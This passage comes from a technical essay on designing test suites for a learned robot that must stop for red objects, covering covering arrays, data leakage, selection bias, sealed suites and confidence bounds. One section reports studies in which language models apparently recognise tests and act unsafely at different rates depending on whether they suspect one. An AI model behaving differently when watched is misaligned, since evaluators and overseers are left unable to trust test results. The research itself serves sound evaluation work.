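The eight factors allow 8 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 192,000 combinations. At two minutes a run, testing each once would take about 267 days nonstop. Some are impossible, since a hose reel fixed to the wall can't cross the corridor or roll towards the robot. Excluding these 16,000 leaves 176,000. Testers have to enter such constraints into their software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which 34 of 36 combinations are valid.

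Software testers had the same problem long before learned robots, and they usually solve it with a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. The number t is the array's strength. At strength two, every kind of object appears in every shade, every shade appears in every lighting, and so on for all 28 pairs of factors. The list can be short because a single run can cover one pair of levels for each of those 28 pairs of factors.

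The number of tests must be at least the product of the t largest numbers of levels. If each run shows one object in one shade, pairing each of 8 kinds of object with each of 5 shades takes at least 8 × 5 = 40 runs, regardless of the other factors. A real array may need somewhat more than this minimum.

| Factors covered together | Least number of tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 40 |
| 3 | 200 |
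| 4 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 4,000 |
| all 8 | 176,000 (valid combinations only) |

A smaller array fits on a page. Four factors with three levels each have 81 combinations, and these nine tests cover every pair:

| Test | Object | Shade | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | box | bright | daylight | fire door |
| 2 | box | dark | lamps | office |
| 3 | box | crimson | dusk | lobby |
| 4 | bag | bright | lamps | lobby |
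| 5 | bag | dark | dusk | fire door |
| 6 | bag | crimson | daylight | office |
| 7 | kettle | bright | dusk | office |
| 8 | kettle | dark | daylight | lobby |
| 9 | kettle | crimson | lamps | fire door |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of their levels. For example, dusk occurs once with each object, each shade and each background. Dark kettles, kettles at dusk and dark things at dusk all appear, but a dark kettle at dusk does not. The nine tests contain only 36 of the 108 possible triples, so a robot that fails only when three particular conditions occur together has a two-in-three chance of passing all nine.

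Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, give a larger example in which ten factors with two levels each have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests cover every combination of levels for any three factors. The number of tests needed to cover t factors at a time grows roughly as v^t log n, where v is the number of levels per factor and n is the number of factors. Adding another factor therefore adds few tests, while adding levels adds many. If the makers can't decide whether the type of floor matters, they may as well include it with two or three levels.

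Random tests cover combinations less efficiently. With 40 runs drawn at random from the robot's table, any particular pair of object and shade has a 36% chance of never coming up. Kuhn and colleagues describe a case with ten factors of four levels each, where 151 well-chosen tests cover every triple but purely random selection needs over 900.

### How many conditions does a failure need?

Covering pairs or triples makes sense only if most failures depend on few conditions. Kuhn and colleagues report that this is true of ordinary software. In a NASA database application, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, two values or fewer triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%. Across the domains that NIST studied, no failure needed more than six values. Testing only pairs may still miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more, and they consider it insufficient for critical systems.

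It is uncertain whether the same holds for a learned policy. An ordinary program may contain a faulty line that runs only when the pressure is low and the volume high, so a test combining those two conditions is enough to find it. A network has no such line, and many small influences may add up to a wrong command. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* describes a fatal crash of a car on autopilot that needed four conditions: a white truck, against a bright sky, at a particular height and angle. NIST recommends covering combinations of five to seven factors for high assurance, which for the stopping robot means at least 4,000 runs. That is reasonable in a simulator but a lot for a test hall. A suite of 200 runs can include at most a fifth of the 1,000 combinations of object, shade, lighting and background.

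Some more direct evidence comes from driving. NIST quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which combinatorial tests of strength three found every type of fault in an automated driving system. Random tests and automated search also found faults, but they did not find every type in every experiment.

Testers can also measure an existing suite's pair coverage by dividing the number of different pairs of levels it includes by the number of valid pairs, which is 622 for the robot's eight factors. Coverage can rise quickly. In an example from NIST (2023), four tests of four two-level factors include 19 of the 24 possible pairs, or 79%. High pair coverage is therefore fairly easy to reach, and the list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage.

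### Four ways of holding out

A suite can cover every pair and still be easy if the robot saw all of those pairs in training. The suite's makers therefore also have to hold some cases out of training, which they can do in four ways.

| What is new in the test | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | two red kettles | a third red kettle |
| Category | balls, boxes and bags | kettles |
| Level of a factor | daylight and lamps | dusk |
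| Combination | kettles by day, boxes at dusk | kettles at dusk |

A new instance is usually the mildest change, because the third kettle probably has much in common with the other two. A new category lacks that similarity. The difficulty of a new level depends on whether it falls between the training levels or outside them. In the earlier example, if a network has trained on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four falls between familiar cases, while forks with two or six fall outside them. People might wonder whether those are forks, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below is even less familiar. Similarly, if the robot has trained at 100 and 500 lux, 300 lux is within that range and 5 lux is outside it. Testers should record which kind of level they tested, since "unfamiliar lighting" could mean either.

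*MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated tests for robot arms that separate these cases. For new instances, the robot trains on some models of an object and is tested on others, while the category tests use kinds of object that never occur in training. The composite tests combine familiar steps in unfamiliar ways, such as two pick-and-place tasks in a row. For a new level, the target objects are on one half of the table in training and on the other half in testing. The best policy succeeded in 63% of trials on familiar single-arm tasks, 55% with new instances, 47% with new compositions and 26% with new categories, though the tasks differ between the sets. The benchmark *PartInstruct* makes finer divisions, with separate levels for object states, instances, combinations of parts, kinds of task and kinds of object. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use it for their own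 robot policy in *Learning Part-Aware Dense 3D Feature Field for Generalizable Articulated Object Manipulation*.

To test new combinations, the makers have to leave some out of training on purpose. Suppose the training drives use all eight kinds of object and all five lightings, but each kind skips one lighting. Training then covers 32 of the 40 pairs, which leaves eight for testing. Each of those eight pairs a familiar object with a familiar lighting, so only the combination is new. If the robot does well on the 32 and badly on the eight, it has probably learned something like "kettle in daylight" instead of handling object and light separately.

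Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use a formula for this. If S is the set of pairs of levels in training and T the set in testing, the share of test pairs that training lacked is

|T \ S| / |T|

For the object and lighting pairs above, this fraction is 8/40, or 20%. It is 0 if training included every test pair and 1 if it included none.

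Cody and colleagues tested whether such gaps predict errors. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and where the image falls on another network's map of similar images. They called an image uncovered if any pair of its factor values was missing from training. At 15 degrees of rotation, the network got 96% of covered images right and 81% of uncovered ones. At 45 degrees the figures were 49% and 18%, and at 90 degrees they were 21% and 9%.

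This answers critics who had found no link between coverage and errors on natural images, but the result depends on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the map, the link disappeared, because the other factors hardly change when a digit turns. So if the robot's makers list only factors that barely affect the camera image, they could get excellent coverage figures that don't help predict failures.

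*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a way to find out which factors matter. Testers leave one combination out of the training data, train a new model from scratch with everything else unchanged, and compare its performance on test cases with and without that combination. For a model that found aircraft in satellite pictures, landscape type and hour of day affected both how many aircraft it missed and how many it falsely reported. The season affected only the misses, and the maximum camera angle affected neither. Testing every pair of levels in the robot's table this way would take 622 rounds of training, so in practice the makers would have to pick the pairs they suspect matter.

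The same article reports a case where coverage helped to explain why a model transferred better in one direction than the other. A model trained on pictures of planes in Southern California did worse in Northern California, but one trained in the north did just as well in the south. The northern pictures covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern pictures covered of the northern pairs.

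### Matched pairs

A covering array spreads the tests out but is poor at showing why one of them failed. Tests 5 and 8 in the small array differ in object, lighting and background, so if the robot fails one and passes the other, any of these could be responsible. To explain a failure, the makers need matched pairs, in which the two cases differ in only one factor.

The most important pair of test cases for this robot is the same scene with a red box and then with a green box. The pair has four possible results.

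| Red box | Green box | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| stops | drives on | The colour made the difference, as intended |
| stops | stops | The robot responds to the box or the place, or always stops |
| drives on | drives on | It doesn't respond to this kind of box here |
| drives on | stops | Some other property, perhaps brightness, outweighs the colour |

Averages can hide these differences. Suppose two policies each run 40 such pairs. The first stops for both boxes in four pairs and for neither in another four. The second stops only for the wrong box in four pairs. Both get the rest right. Each policy then has four misses and four false stops, so its miss rate and false-stop rate are both 10%. But the second policy may be following a rule such as "stop for bright things", which its makers would want to know before using it in a dim corridor.

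An easy way to get many pairs is to run the whole 40-case array twice, once in the five shades of red and once with each object in another colour. That takes 80 runs and tests for misses and false stops under the same conditions. Green shouldn't be the only other colour. The best choices have whatever feature of red objects the robot might be using as a proxy cue. A yellow box, for example, tests for the "high red value" rule. Orange, pink and brown boxes test how close to red an object can be without causing a stop. The suite should also include the large green ball at the fire door and the empty fire door. The right response to a white box under the red exit lamp depends on whether the makers use the factory's definition of red or the hospital's.

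In other pairs, the right response should stay the same. The robot should stop for a red bag whether the bag is in daylight or under ceiling lamps, and whether it is in front of brick or glass. If the robot's behaviour changes within a pair, one of the two responses must be wrong.

Matched pairs also help if the robot drives into the small red kettle in the lobby, a failure that several wrong rules could explain. The testers can change one thing at a time from the training case: a small ball at the door, a large kettle at the door, a large ball in the lobby. If only one of these runs fails, that change is a likely cause. If all three pass, the failure needs at least two of the changes together, and the testers can start from the failing case and restore one familiar feature at a time. In a simulator they can repeat everything else exactly, but a real robot never starts from exactly the same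 spot twice, so each case in a pair needs several runs.

Other objects in the scene are useful for a similar reason. Wilcox and colleagues put several possible targets in every scene, so that a policy can't work out its task from the objects on the table alone. They then count how often a policy completes another possible task instead of the assigned one, which separates choosing the wrong object from dropping the right one. Putting a green box and a red box in the same corridor would show which one the stopping robot stops for.

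### Deciding automatically what counts as a stop

Nobody wants to watch thousands of runs and argue about each. Kuhn and colleagues point out that generating 1,000 tests is of little help if the testers can't say what should happen in each, which software engineers call the oracle problem. For the robot, the answer is a set of rules that a program can apply to the log of positions and speeds. The hospital's could look like this:

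1. Each run begins with three metres of empty corridor. A robot that stands still there has made a false stop, whatever comes later.
2. With a red object in its path, the robot must slow to below 1 cm/s while it is still at least 0.3 metres away, and stay there until the path is clear.
3. With any other object, it must steer round and reach the end of the corridor within a time limit, without standing still.
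4. A run counts only if the red object came into view early enough for the brakes to work.

The last rule depends on speed. With the brakes and the 0.2-second delay described earlier, the robot needs 0.7 metres to stop from 1 m/s and about 0.23 metres from 0.5 m/s. The robot must also leave a gap of 0.3 metres, so the object must be visible from at least 1 metre in the fast runs and 0.53 metres in the slow ones. A person should still check a sample of the verdicts, since the rules can contain mistakes too.

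Borderline shades need separate treatment. People disagree about whether a muted red counts as red, so a robot that drives past a muted red bag hasn't clearly made a mistake. One option is to count misses only for shades that nearly everyone calls red, and false stops only for colours that almost nobody calls red. For shades in between, the testers could set out a row of boxes that runs in small steps from red to orange and record how often the robot stops for each. This would show where the robot's boundary between red and orange lies, and repeating the test at dusk would show whether it moves. The makers can then decide whether that boundary is acceptable.

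### Tests written one situation at a time

Some situations don't fit well into a table of factors. Someone may remove the red box while the robot waits, or a red bag may disappear behind a trolley before the robot reaches it. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, developed a method for such cases based on the unit test from software engineering. In a unit test, a programmer writes down a tricky input and the result it should give.

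Their agents played a version of Overcooked, a computer game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both earn points only when they serve. The agents learned by playing with computer models of human partners, and the researchers wanted to know whether the agents would also cope with odd kitchens and odd partners.

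The designers first thought of three kinds of situation. Some concerned the state of the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on the counter. Others concerned the partner, such as one who insists on walking through the spot where the agent is standing. The third kind required memory. For example, the agent can tell that its partner has stopped moving altogether only by watching for a while, and it should then take over the partner's work. The designers turned each situation into a concrete starting position with a required response and a time limit. They made several versions of each, with the objects and players in slightly different places, because such details can change a learned agent's behaviour a lot. If it wasn't obvious what the agent ought to do, they dropped the case. Finally, they watched the trained agents, played in ways that went against the agents' habits, and added tests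 for the weaknesses they noticed. This last step also helps answer the objection that designers test only what they think of, because the agent's behaviour can reveal cases they hadn't thought of.

The finished suite has ten types of test. To check it, Knott and colleagues ran it on a hand-written planning program that they expected to act sensibly in most situations. The program passed 86% of the kitchen tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. None of the learned agents scored above 65% overall.

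They then compared the test scores with each agent's average reward when playing with 20 partner models it hadn't trained with. The two measures often disagreed. In one experiment, training games began from positions that had come up between human players, instead of always from the standard start. The agents' test scores mostly rose, while their average reward stayed the same or fell. Anyone looking only at the reward would have judged the change useless or harmful. In another experiment, agents trained with a mixture of two types of partner model earned clearly more reward than those trained with one type, but did about equally well on the tests. Knott and colleagues think this is because the 20 partners used to measure reward were the same sort of mixture, so this held-out test gave an advantage to agents trained with similar partners.

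Knott and colleagues showed that average reward hid differences in behaviour that a person would recognise as important. Their study can't show that the test scores are a better guide than average reward to play with real people. They tried games with human partners early on, but people's play varied so much that they would have needed huge samples. They also stress that even a perfect score wouldn't prove an agent robust, and that a suite is never final.

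For the stopping robot, a few dozen hand-written situations would complement the covering array. The array includes combinations nobody would think to write down, but a table of shades and lighting conditions can't describe sequences of events, so the hand-written tests would cover those.

### A coverage map that changes with the results

After a few hundred runs, the makers need a way to see where they have tested and what went wrong. Chip designers developed one called coverage-driven verification. Hollander was one of its originators, and according to Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug*, it became the standard method for chips and is now heavily used for driverless cars. In Foretellix's *Coverage-driven alignment* (2026), he proposes also using it to train and test the conduct of AI models, which he calls an argument for importing a method, not a result. A wheeled robot is much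 closer to driverless cars, where he has years of experience with the method.

The method begins by crossing two factors and treating each pair of levels as a bucket. The testers choose everything else at random in each run. For every bucket they record how many runs it has had, compared with the number they planned, and how many of those failed. With 50 planned runs per bucket, part of the robot's coverage map might look like this:

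| Object | Lighting | Runs | Coverage | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | dusk | 12 | 24% | 0% |
| Bag | daylight | 50 | 100% | 2% |
| Cushion | low sun | 48 | 96% | 12.5% |

The map shows that the kettle's perfect record at dusk rests on 12 runs, so the testers need to do more there before trusting it. To explain the cushion's six misses, they can follow Hollander's advice and run many slightly different versions of the failed test, to see whether the failure was a fluke and how far the problem extends. If low sun also causes misses with bags and buckets, the problem is the sun rather than the cushion.

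The fix depends on the kind of fault. If the map already had a bucket for the failing cases but training included too few of them, the makers can add training data for the whole area. Hollander warns against adding only the cases that failed. If nobody had thought of the area, the fault is a spec bug, and the makers have to add the area to the specification and the map before they can fix it. Either way, they then retrain the robot and test every bucket again with fresh cases. Some faults may remain even then, and the makers can keep the robot out of the lobby in the late afternoon or have it call an operator there.

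The testers also revise the map as results come in. If two factors interact strongly with a third, they cross all three. If the robot behaves differently when the low sun is in front of it than when the sun is behind it, they split the "low sun" level in two. Anyone who suspects that another factor matters can add it to a temporary copy of the map, try a few dozen runs and discard the copy if they find no effect.

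A map like this gives rare and common situations similar amounts of attention, and critics can fairly object that its overall failure rate isn't the one that users will see. Suppose the robot misses 1% of red objects in ordinary light, 5% at dusk and 40% in low sun. With equal numbers of tests, the average is 15.3%. But if 90% of its encounters with red objects happen in ordinary light, 9% at dusk and 1% in low sun, the expected miss rate in use is

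0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.75%

The solution is to separate testing from weighting. The testers spread their runs evenly across the buckets, or concentrate them on the worst ones, and then multiply each bucket's failure rate by its share of real use. A representative sample of 100 encounters would include about one in low sun, which is too few to find the fault, even though low sun accounts for almost a quarter of the expected misses. The makers can also give extra weight to buckets where a miss would hurt someone, provided they report the resulting figure separately from the expected rate.

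The weights are often less certain than the failure rates. Knott and colleagues argue that nobody can know the true mix of situations in advance, because people change their behaviour once the machine arrives. Hospital staff who learn that the robot stops for red, for example, may start marking doors with red tape. Hollander recommends recording which buckets a deployed system lands in, feeding those figures back into the tests, and halting deployment if they differ greatly from what the testers expected. Weighting also fails if someone deliberately looks for the weak spot. The 1.75% means very little once a visitor discovers that the robot ignores red cushions in low sun and can make it miss every time.

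## Keeping the tests out of training

A red kettle in a corridor at dusk is a good test of the robot only if neither that kettle nor that corridor influenced the policy. Developers can break this condition without noticing. They may save the same recorded drive in both the training and test folders, put parts of one video in each set, build on a model whose training data is unlisted, or run the same suite so often that they end up choosing a policy that happens to do well on it.

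### Copies and near-copies

Sometimes the same recording is in both the training and test sets. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) checked the 128 datasets in the UCR archive, a public collection of time series, and found exact copies of training series in 17 of the test sets. In one of these, 37% of the test series had a copy in the training set. Another 24 datasets had a split that didn't suit the task. One of these, a dataset of hand movements, should have tested whether a program recognises the grasps of people absent from its training data, but all five people appeared in both sets.

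In a simulator, reusing a seed can cause the same problem. The seed is the starting number for randomly arranging a scene, and the same seed gives the same scene. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid robots doing housework, therefore uses seeds 1 to 199 for demonstrations and seeds from 620,000 upwards for tests. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), a study of pretrained robot policies, acknowledges that it hasn't fully established such a separation.

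Near-copies are harder to spot. Suppose the stopping robot's camera takes ten pictures a second, and a program randomly sets aside a fifth of them for testing. The chance that the pictures just before and just after a test picture are both in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so 96% of the test pictures have an almost identical neighbour in training. Keeping all the pictures from a drive together solves this, but if the makers want to test the robot on unfamiliar boxes, a second drive past the same box from another angle is still a near-copy. They should group the recordings by whatever ought to be new in the test, such as the box or the corridor, and put each group entirely in training or entirely in testing.

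*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of data-centre hardware, automates part of this. A program reduces each picture to a fingerprint of 64 bits and groups pictures whose fingerprints differ from a central one in at most six bits. The leakage rate is then

L = test pictures with a group-mate in training ÷ all test pictures

Splitting the pictures by group makes L zero, whereas splitting them at random makes it 0.75. Such a fingerprint would probably not match pictures of the front and back of the same red box, so the robot's makers also need to log which physical box they used in each run.

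Leakage can raise scores a lot. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined six datasets of malicious software represented as pictures. Keeping near-copies of the test pictures out of training cut accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 percentage points on the four datasets with substantial leakage and had no measurable effect on the other two. Removing copies also shrinks the training set, which could itself lower accuracy, but accuracy did not recover when a further experiment added duplicates of the training pictures while still keeping out copies of the test pictures.

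In an example from driving, which is closer to the robot, *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) tested networks that map the road around a car. When the test places no longer overlapped with the training places, average scores fell by more than 35 points out of 100 on one dataset and 12 on another. The networks had apparently learned to recognise where they were and recall the map. A stopping robot that brakes whenever it reaches the fire door is similarly relying on location. A test in that corridor is still fair if the robot will only work there.

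If the makers find an overlap, they should remove the leaked recordings from the training set or, failing that, from the test set. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) recommends this for images, and found that models memorise nearly identical images as well as identical ones.

### Training data that nobody has listed

Makers who start from a large pretrained policy also inherit its training data. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) lists the sources of about 38,100 hours of demonstrations, nearly two-thirds of which are videos of human hands that a program redrew as robot arms. But the policy builds on Qwen-VL, a model already trained on images and text, so the list doesn't cover all the data behind the policy. The training data of a base model for the stopping robot might include a picture of the test kettle from a shop's catalogue, or photographs of the hospital lobby.

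Test material that leaks into training matters more if the answer leaks with it. *RoboGaze* (2026), which tests how well models spot faults in videos of robots, generated all its clips afresh, so no model can have seen them, but the clips' opening scenes and instructions came from public datasets. Recognising one might help a model work out what the robot is attempting, but not whether the attempt goes wrong. Similarly, a catalogue photograph of the red kettle doesn't show the robot stopping for it. A published test video with the verdict attached would be a much bigger problem.

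One check is to compare a model's scores on the old tests with its scores on cases newer than the model. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) did this for models that generate robot videos, because its tests came from a public dataset that might have overlapped with their training data. It gave one model 30 cases from a dataset released after that model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the five average scores differed from those on the old cases by at most 0.032. A large drop would have suggested memorisation, although harder new cases could also have caused one.

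### The best of 100 equally good policies

Finally, the tests can influence training without being copied, if the makers use them to choose which version of the policy to keep. The makers will train many versions and have to choose one, preferably without running each on a real corridor. A low error on held-out recordings can mislead, as the policy that couldn't start moving showed. Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024) also found this error a poor guide to choosing a version. On a simulated pushing task, the error more than doubled between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps, while the success rate rose from 40% to about 63%. That leaves test drives, and the makers may be tempted to use the test suite for them.

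Suppose they have 100 versions, each of which would stop for 80% of red objects in the long run, and they run each version on 50 tests with a red object. The average version stops in 40 runs. If X is the number of stops for one version and the versions' luck is independent, the expected score of the best one is

E[best] = Σ (1 − P(X ≤ k)^100), summed over k = 0 to 49

which comes to about 46.4 stops, or 93%. The winner's score thus overstates its true rate by 13 percentage points, although it is no better than the rest. A single version has only a 5% chance of scoring 45 or more, but the best of 100 does so 99% of the time. With ten versions, the expected best score is 88%. With 100 versions and 500 tests each, it is about 84%. On 50 fresh tests, the winner would again stop in about 40.

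The size of the bias in the example depends on the assumption that each version's luck is independent. If every version failed the same ten tests, they would all score 40 and the winner's score would not be too high. Real versions share some failures, so the bias is usually smaller than in the example. They also differ in quality, so choosing by score tends to find a better policy, even if the winner's score is too high.

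In recent robot studies, the effect is mixed with other causes. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) repaired a compressed policy by further training and chose a version that succeeded in 24 of 36 selection runs. That version succeeded in 18 of 36 runs on layouts held back until then. Part of the drop may be because the repair data came from the selection layouts. Two neighbouring versions scored 20 and 21 on the new layouts, but the paper reports the 18 because switching to either would have meant using the final test to choose. In *BiGym 2.0*, the best of about 20 saved versions scored on average 5.5 to 13.6 points more than the last five, depending on the training method. Some of that gap came from a real decline late in training. The benchmark reports the average of the last five, so nobody has to choose a version.

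Using the same runs to select and score versions of a robot doesn't necessarily change which method scores higher. *SOAR* (2026) first reported robot scores from the same runs it had used to select its versions. In separate runs without any selection, it still outscored a rival method in all five groups of tasks.

The best-known evidence that reusing a test set does little harm comes from image recognition. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two long-used image collections. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models that had done better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones too, and their lead grew. If overuse had caused the drop, the most heavily tuned models should have lost some of their lead. Recht and colleagues instead attribute the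 drop to slightly harder images.

This is good news for large test sets, but it doesn't carry over to 50 corridor runs. The ImageNet test has 50,000 images. If 100 policies that each succeed 80% of the time were each tested that many times, the best score would overstate the true rate by less than half a percentage point.

### Sealing the final suite

The simplest remedy is to have two suites. The makers use a development suite as often as they like, to find faults and compare versions. They run the final suite once, on the version they have already chosen, and report that score whatever it is.

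Keeping the final suite out of training takes discipline, so another organisation could hold it. That organisation would keep the objects and the list of scenes secret, run the tests itself and give the makers only the miss rate and false-stop rate. It would also have to clear the robot's memory afterwards, because the camera records every test case. The makers would learn less this way, since they couldn't tell from two rates why the robot hit a cushion.

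Even a sealed suite becomes less reliable if the makers submit version after version. They can limit the submissions or use the same recipe to generate new kettles, corridors and combinations for each release. The new cases may be harder or easier by accident, as the rebuilt image tests were, so the makers should run the previous release on the new suite too. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines for research on choosing and tuning algorithms, warns that researchers can't keep renewing benchmarks as fast as developers train language models. Renewing the tests is more manageable for one company's robot, at least in a simulator, where the makers only need to change the seed. Physical tests are harder to renew, because the makers would have to buy and film forty new red objects for every release.

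### A holdout that can answer many questions

Theorists have also looked for a way to reuse one test set safely. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) applied differential privacy, a method for protecting personal records by ensuring that published answers hardly depend on any one person. If the answers about a test suite hardly depend on any one test, the makers can't fit their policy to the quirks of particular tests.

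*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) turns this into an algorithm called Thresholdout. It has a training set, a holdout set of n cases, a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. When the makers ask for a policy's score, it works as follows:

1. It computes the score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than roughly T, it returns the training score, which reveals very little about the holdout.
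3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and takes one unit from the budget.
4. Once the budget has run out, it stops answering.

Noise also blurs the threshold. The guarantee is that replacing any one holdout case changes the probability of any series of answers by a factor of at most e^ε, where

ε = 2B / (σn)

With 10,000 cases, a noise level of 0.02 and a budget of 10, ε is 0.1 and the factor is about 1.1. With 50 cases, ε is 20 and the factor is almost 500 million, which is too large to guarantee anything. To get ε down to 0.1 with that few cases, the makers would need a noise level of 4, or 400 percentage points. Thresholdout may therefore suit a large simulated suite, but it is unlikely to suit a set of physical runs.

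The method also works best when the training set and the held-out suite are alike. The makers designed their suite to differ from the training drives, so the two scores may differ widely every time and soon use up the budget. They could use the development suite in place of the training set, provided both suites were made the same way.

The same work gives another argument that requires no noise and relies on how few bits the answers contain. If the final suite returns only "pass" or "fail", ten answers can form at most 1,024 different histories, so the eleventh policy is one of at most 1,024 candidates. With 1,000 independent tests, by a standard bound, the chance that a given policy scores ten percentage points too high is at most e^−20, about two in a billion. The chance that any of the 1,024 candidates does so is therefore at most about two in a million. With 50 tests, the bound for a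 single policy is 37%, so this argument also needs a large suite.

### When a test finds a failure

Suppose the robot drives into a red cushion in low sun during a held-out test. If the makers add that run to training, the robot will probably stop for that cushion next time, but the run will no longer test how it handles anything unfamiliar. If they keep the run out of training, they knowingly leave a fault in the robot.

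As with any gap in the coverage map, the makers should train on the whole pattern but keep some related cases out of training. Before anyone works on the repair, a tester sets up perhaps 40 related cases with other cushions, windows and times of day, gives half to the trainers and seals the rest. *VeriSkill* (2026) does something similar for AI agents that check programs. It develops a repair from some failures, then tests it on separate cases with the same failure pattern. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives a robot example, in which a gripper closes beside a moka pot's handle and a new angle of approach has to work first on the scenes used for debugging and then on held-out ones. If the stopping robot passes the cases with familiar cushions but fails the sealed ones, it has memorised cushions. If the makers then try ten more repairs on the same sealed cases and keep the best,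 that repair may have passed by luck, so they need new cases to test it.

Testers should also rerun the old policy before crediting the repair with any improvement. In *TactiNavi* (2026), a study of a language-model coach for a computer game, the unchanged first version succeeded on 38.4% of its earlier failures when it was rerun, while its overall score barely changed.

The original failure is still useful as a regression test, which checks that something that works now keeps working. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) compared ways of writing such tests for software agents. When the tests required an exact match with an earlier answer, scores were 26.2 points lower on hidden tests, which included reworded requests, than on tests the agents had seen. When the tests checked the behaviour itself, the drop was only 5.8 points. This suggests testing whether the robot stops at least 0.3 metres away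 rather than whether it repeats last month's path.

Regression tests matter because fixing one failure can cause others. After training on cushions in low sun, the robot might stop for orange bins, or for anything in glare. *SkillCycle* (2026), which revises written guidance for simulated household agents, rejected one revision because it fixed three cases but broke six others, and accepted only two of ten revisions. One change in *TactiNavi* raised correctness by 25.0 points on its target situations and lowered it by 20.8 points on the rest.

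Even a check for lost successes can miss the damage a revision does. In *Alignment Drives Reuse*, Wang, Yang and Zhou (2026) had language models write programs for simulated robots and revise a shared set of skills after each batch of trials. They kept a revision only if no checked case got worse and at least one got better, or if the robot did equally well in fewer steps. Scores on held-out scenes mostly rose, but one revision made the arm stop whenever the gripper no longer detected an object in its grasp. That revision had passed tests on eight training cases, with no earlier success lost and one new success.

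The new success had never triggered the stopping check. When Wang and colleagues replayed an older program that had put a mug on a coffee machine's tray, the check halted the arm too early and the mug ended up outside the tray. The program worked again when they bypassed only that check. The eight cases had not included this program. The stopping robot's makers should therefore rerun as many old successes as they can after each repair, especially those that involve the changed behaviour.

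### Robots that may recognise a test

Some robots take their commands from a general language model, which may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguish internally between test prompts and prompts from ordinary use. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often. The evidence for robots is weaker so far. *SayDo* (2026) gave such models hazardous tasks in simulation. Their visible reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 19% of episodes with a single exchange and 6% of episodes where the model controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these suspicious episodes, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it showed suspicion and 39% of its others.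 Such a difference could make a robot look safer in tests than it is in use, although the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse to pour a liquid, but then poured it.

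## How many tests are enough: what a pass rate proves

If the stopping robot's sealed final suite has only ten runs, a perfect score is weak evidence that the robot hardly ever misses. A robot that misses one red object in twenty would still have a 60% chance of getting that score. How much a perfect score proves depends on how many runs there were and how the testers chose them.

### A clean record

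Call the robot's true miss rate p, and suppose the testers draw each case independently and at random from the conditions they care about. The chance of a correct stop in one run is 1 − p, so the chance of n correct stops in a row is (1 − p)^n. The testers then look for the miss rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Any miss rate above p makes the clean record less likely, so p is an upper bound with 95% confidence.

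| Correct stops, no misses | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

So if the robot stops in all 300 runs with a red object, that supports a miss rate under 1%, though 299 runs would be enough. Measuring the false-stop rate takes another 300 runs without a red object. To allow for some bad luck, the makers can decide beforehand to accept one miss in 473 runs or two in 628, either of which supports the same 1% limit.

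The 95% describes the test method, not the probability that this particular robot misses less than 1% of the time. Among robots that miss 1% or more of the time, at most one in twenty would complete 300 runs without a miss. To get the probability for their own robot, the makers would have to say how likely they thought each miss rate was before testing. If they thought all rates were equally likely, that probability would also be about 95%.

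*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that 20 successes in 20 trials imply a success rate of at least 83.2%, while the table implies 86.1%. Both are correct. The survey uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one.

### When some runs fail

Most test series include a few misses, and testers then need a range for the true miss rate. The simplest range is the observed miss rate, p̂, plus or minus about two standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of p̂(1 − p̂)/n and n is the number of runs. With 10 misses in 20 runs, this gives 50% plus or minus 22 percentage points. The formula fails when there are no misses, because it gives 0% with no margin of error.

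The Wilson interval avoids this. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robots with multi-fingered hands, writes its two ends as

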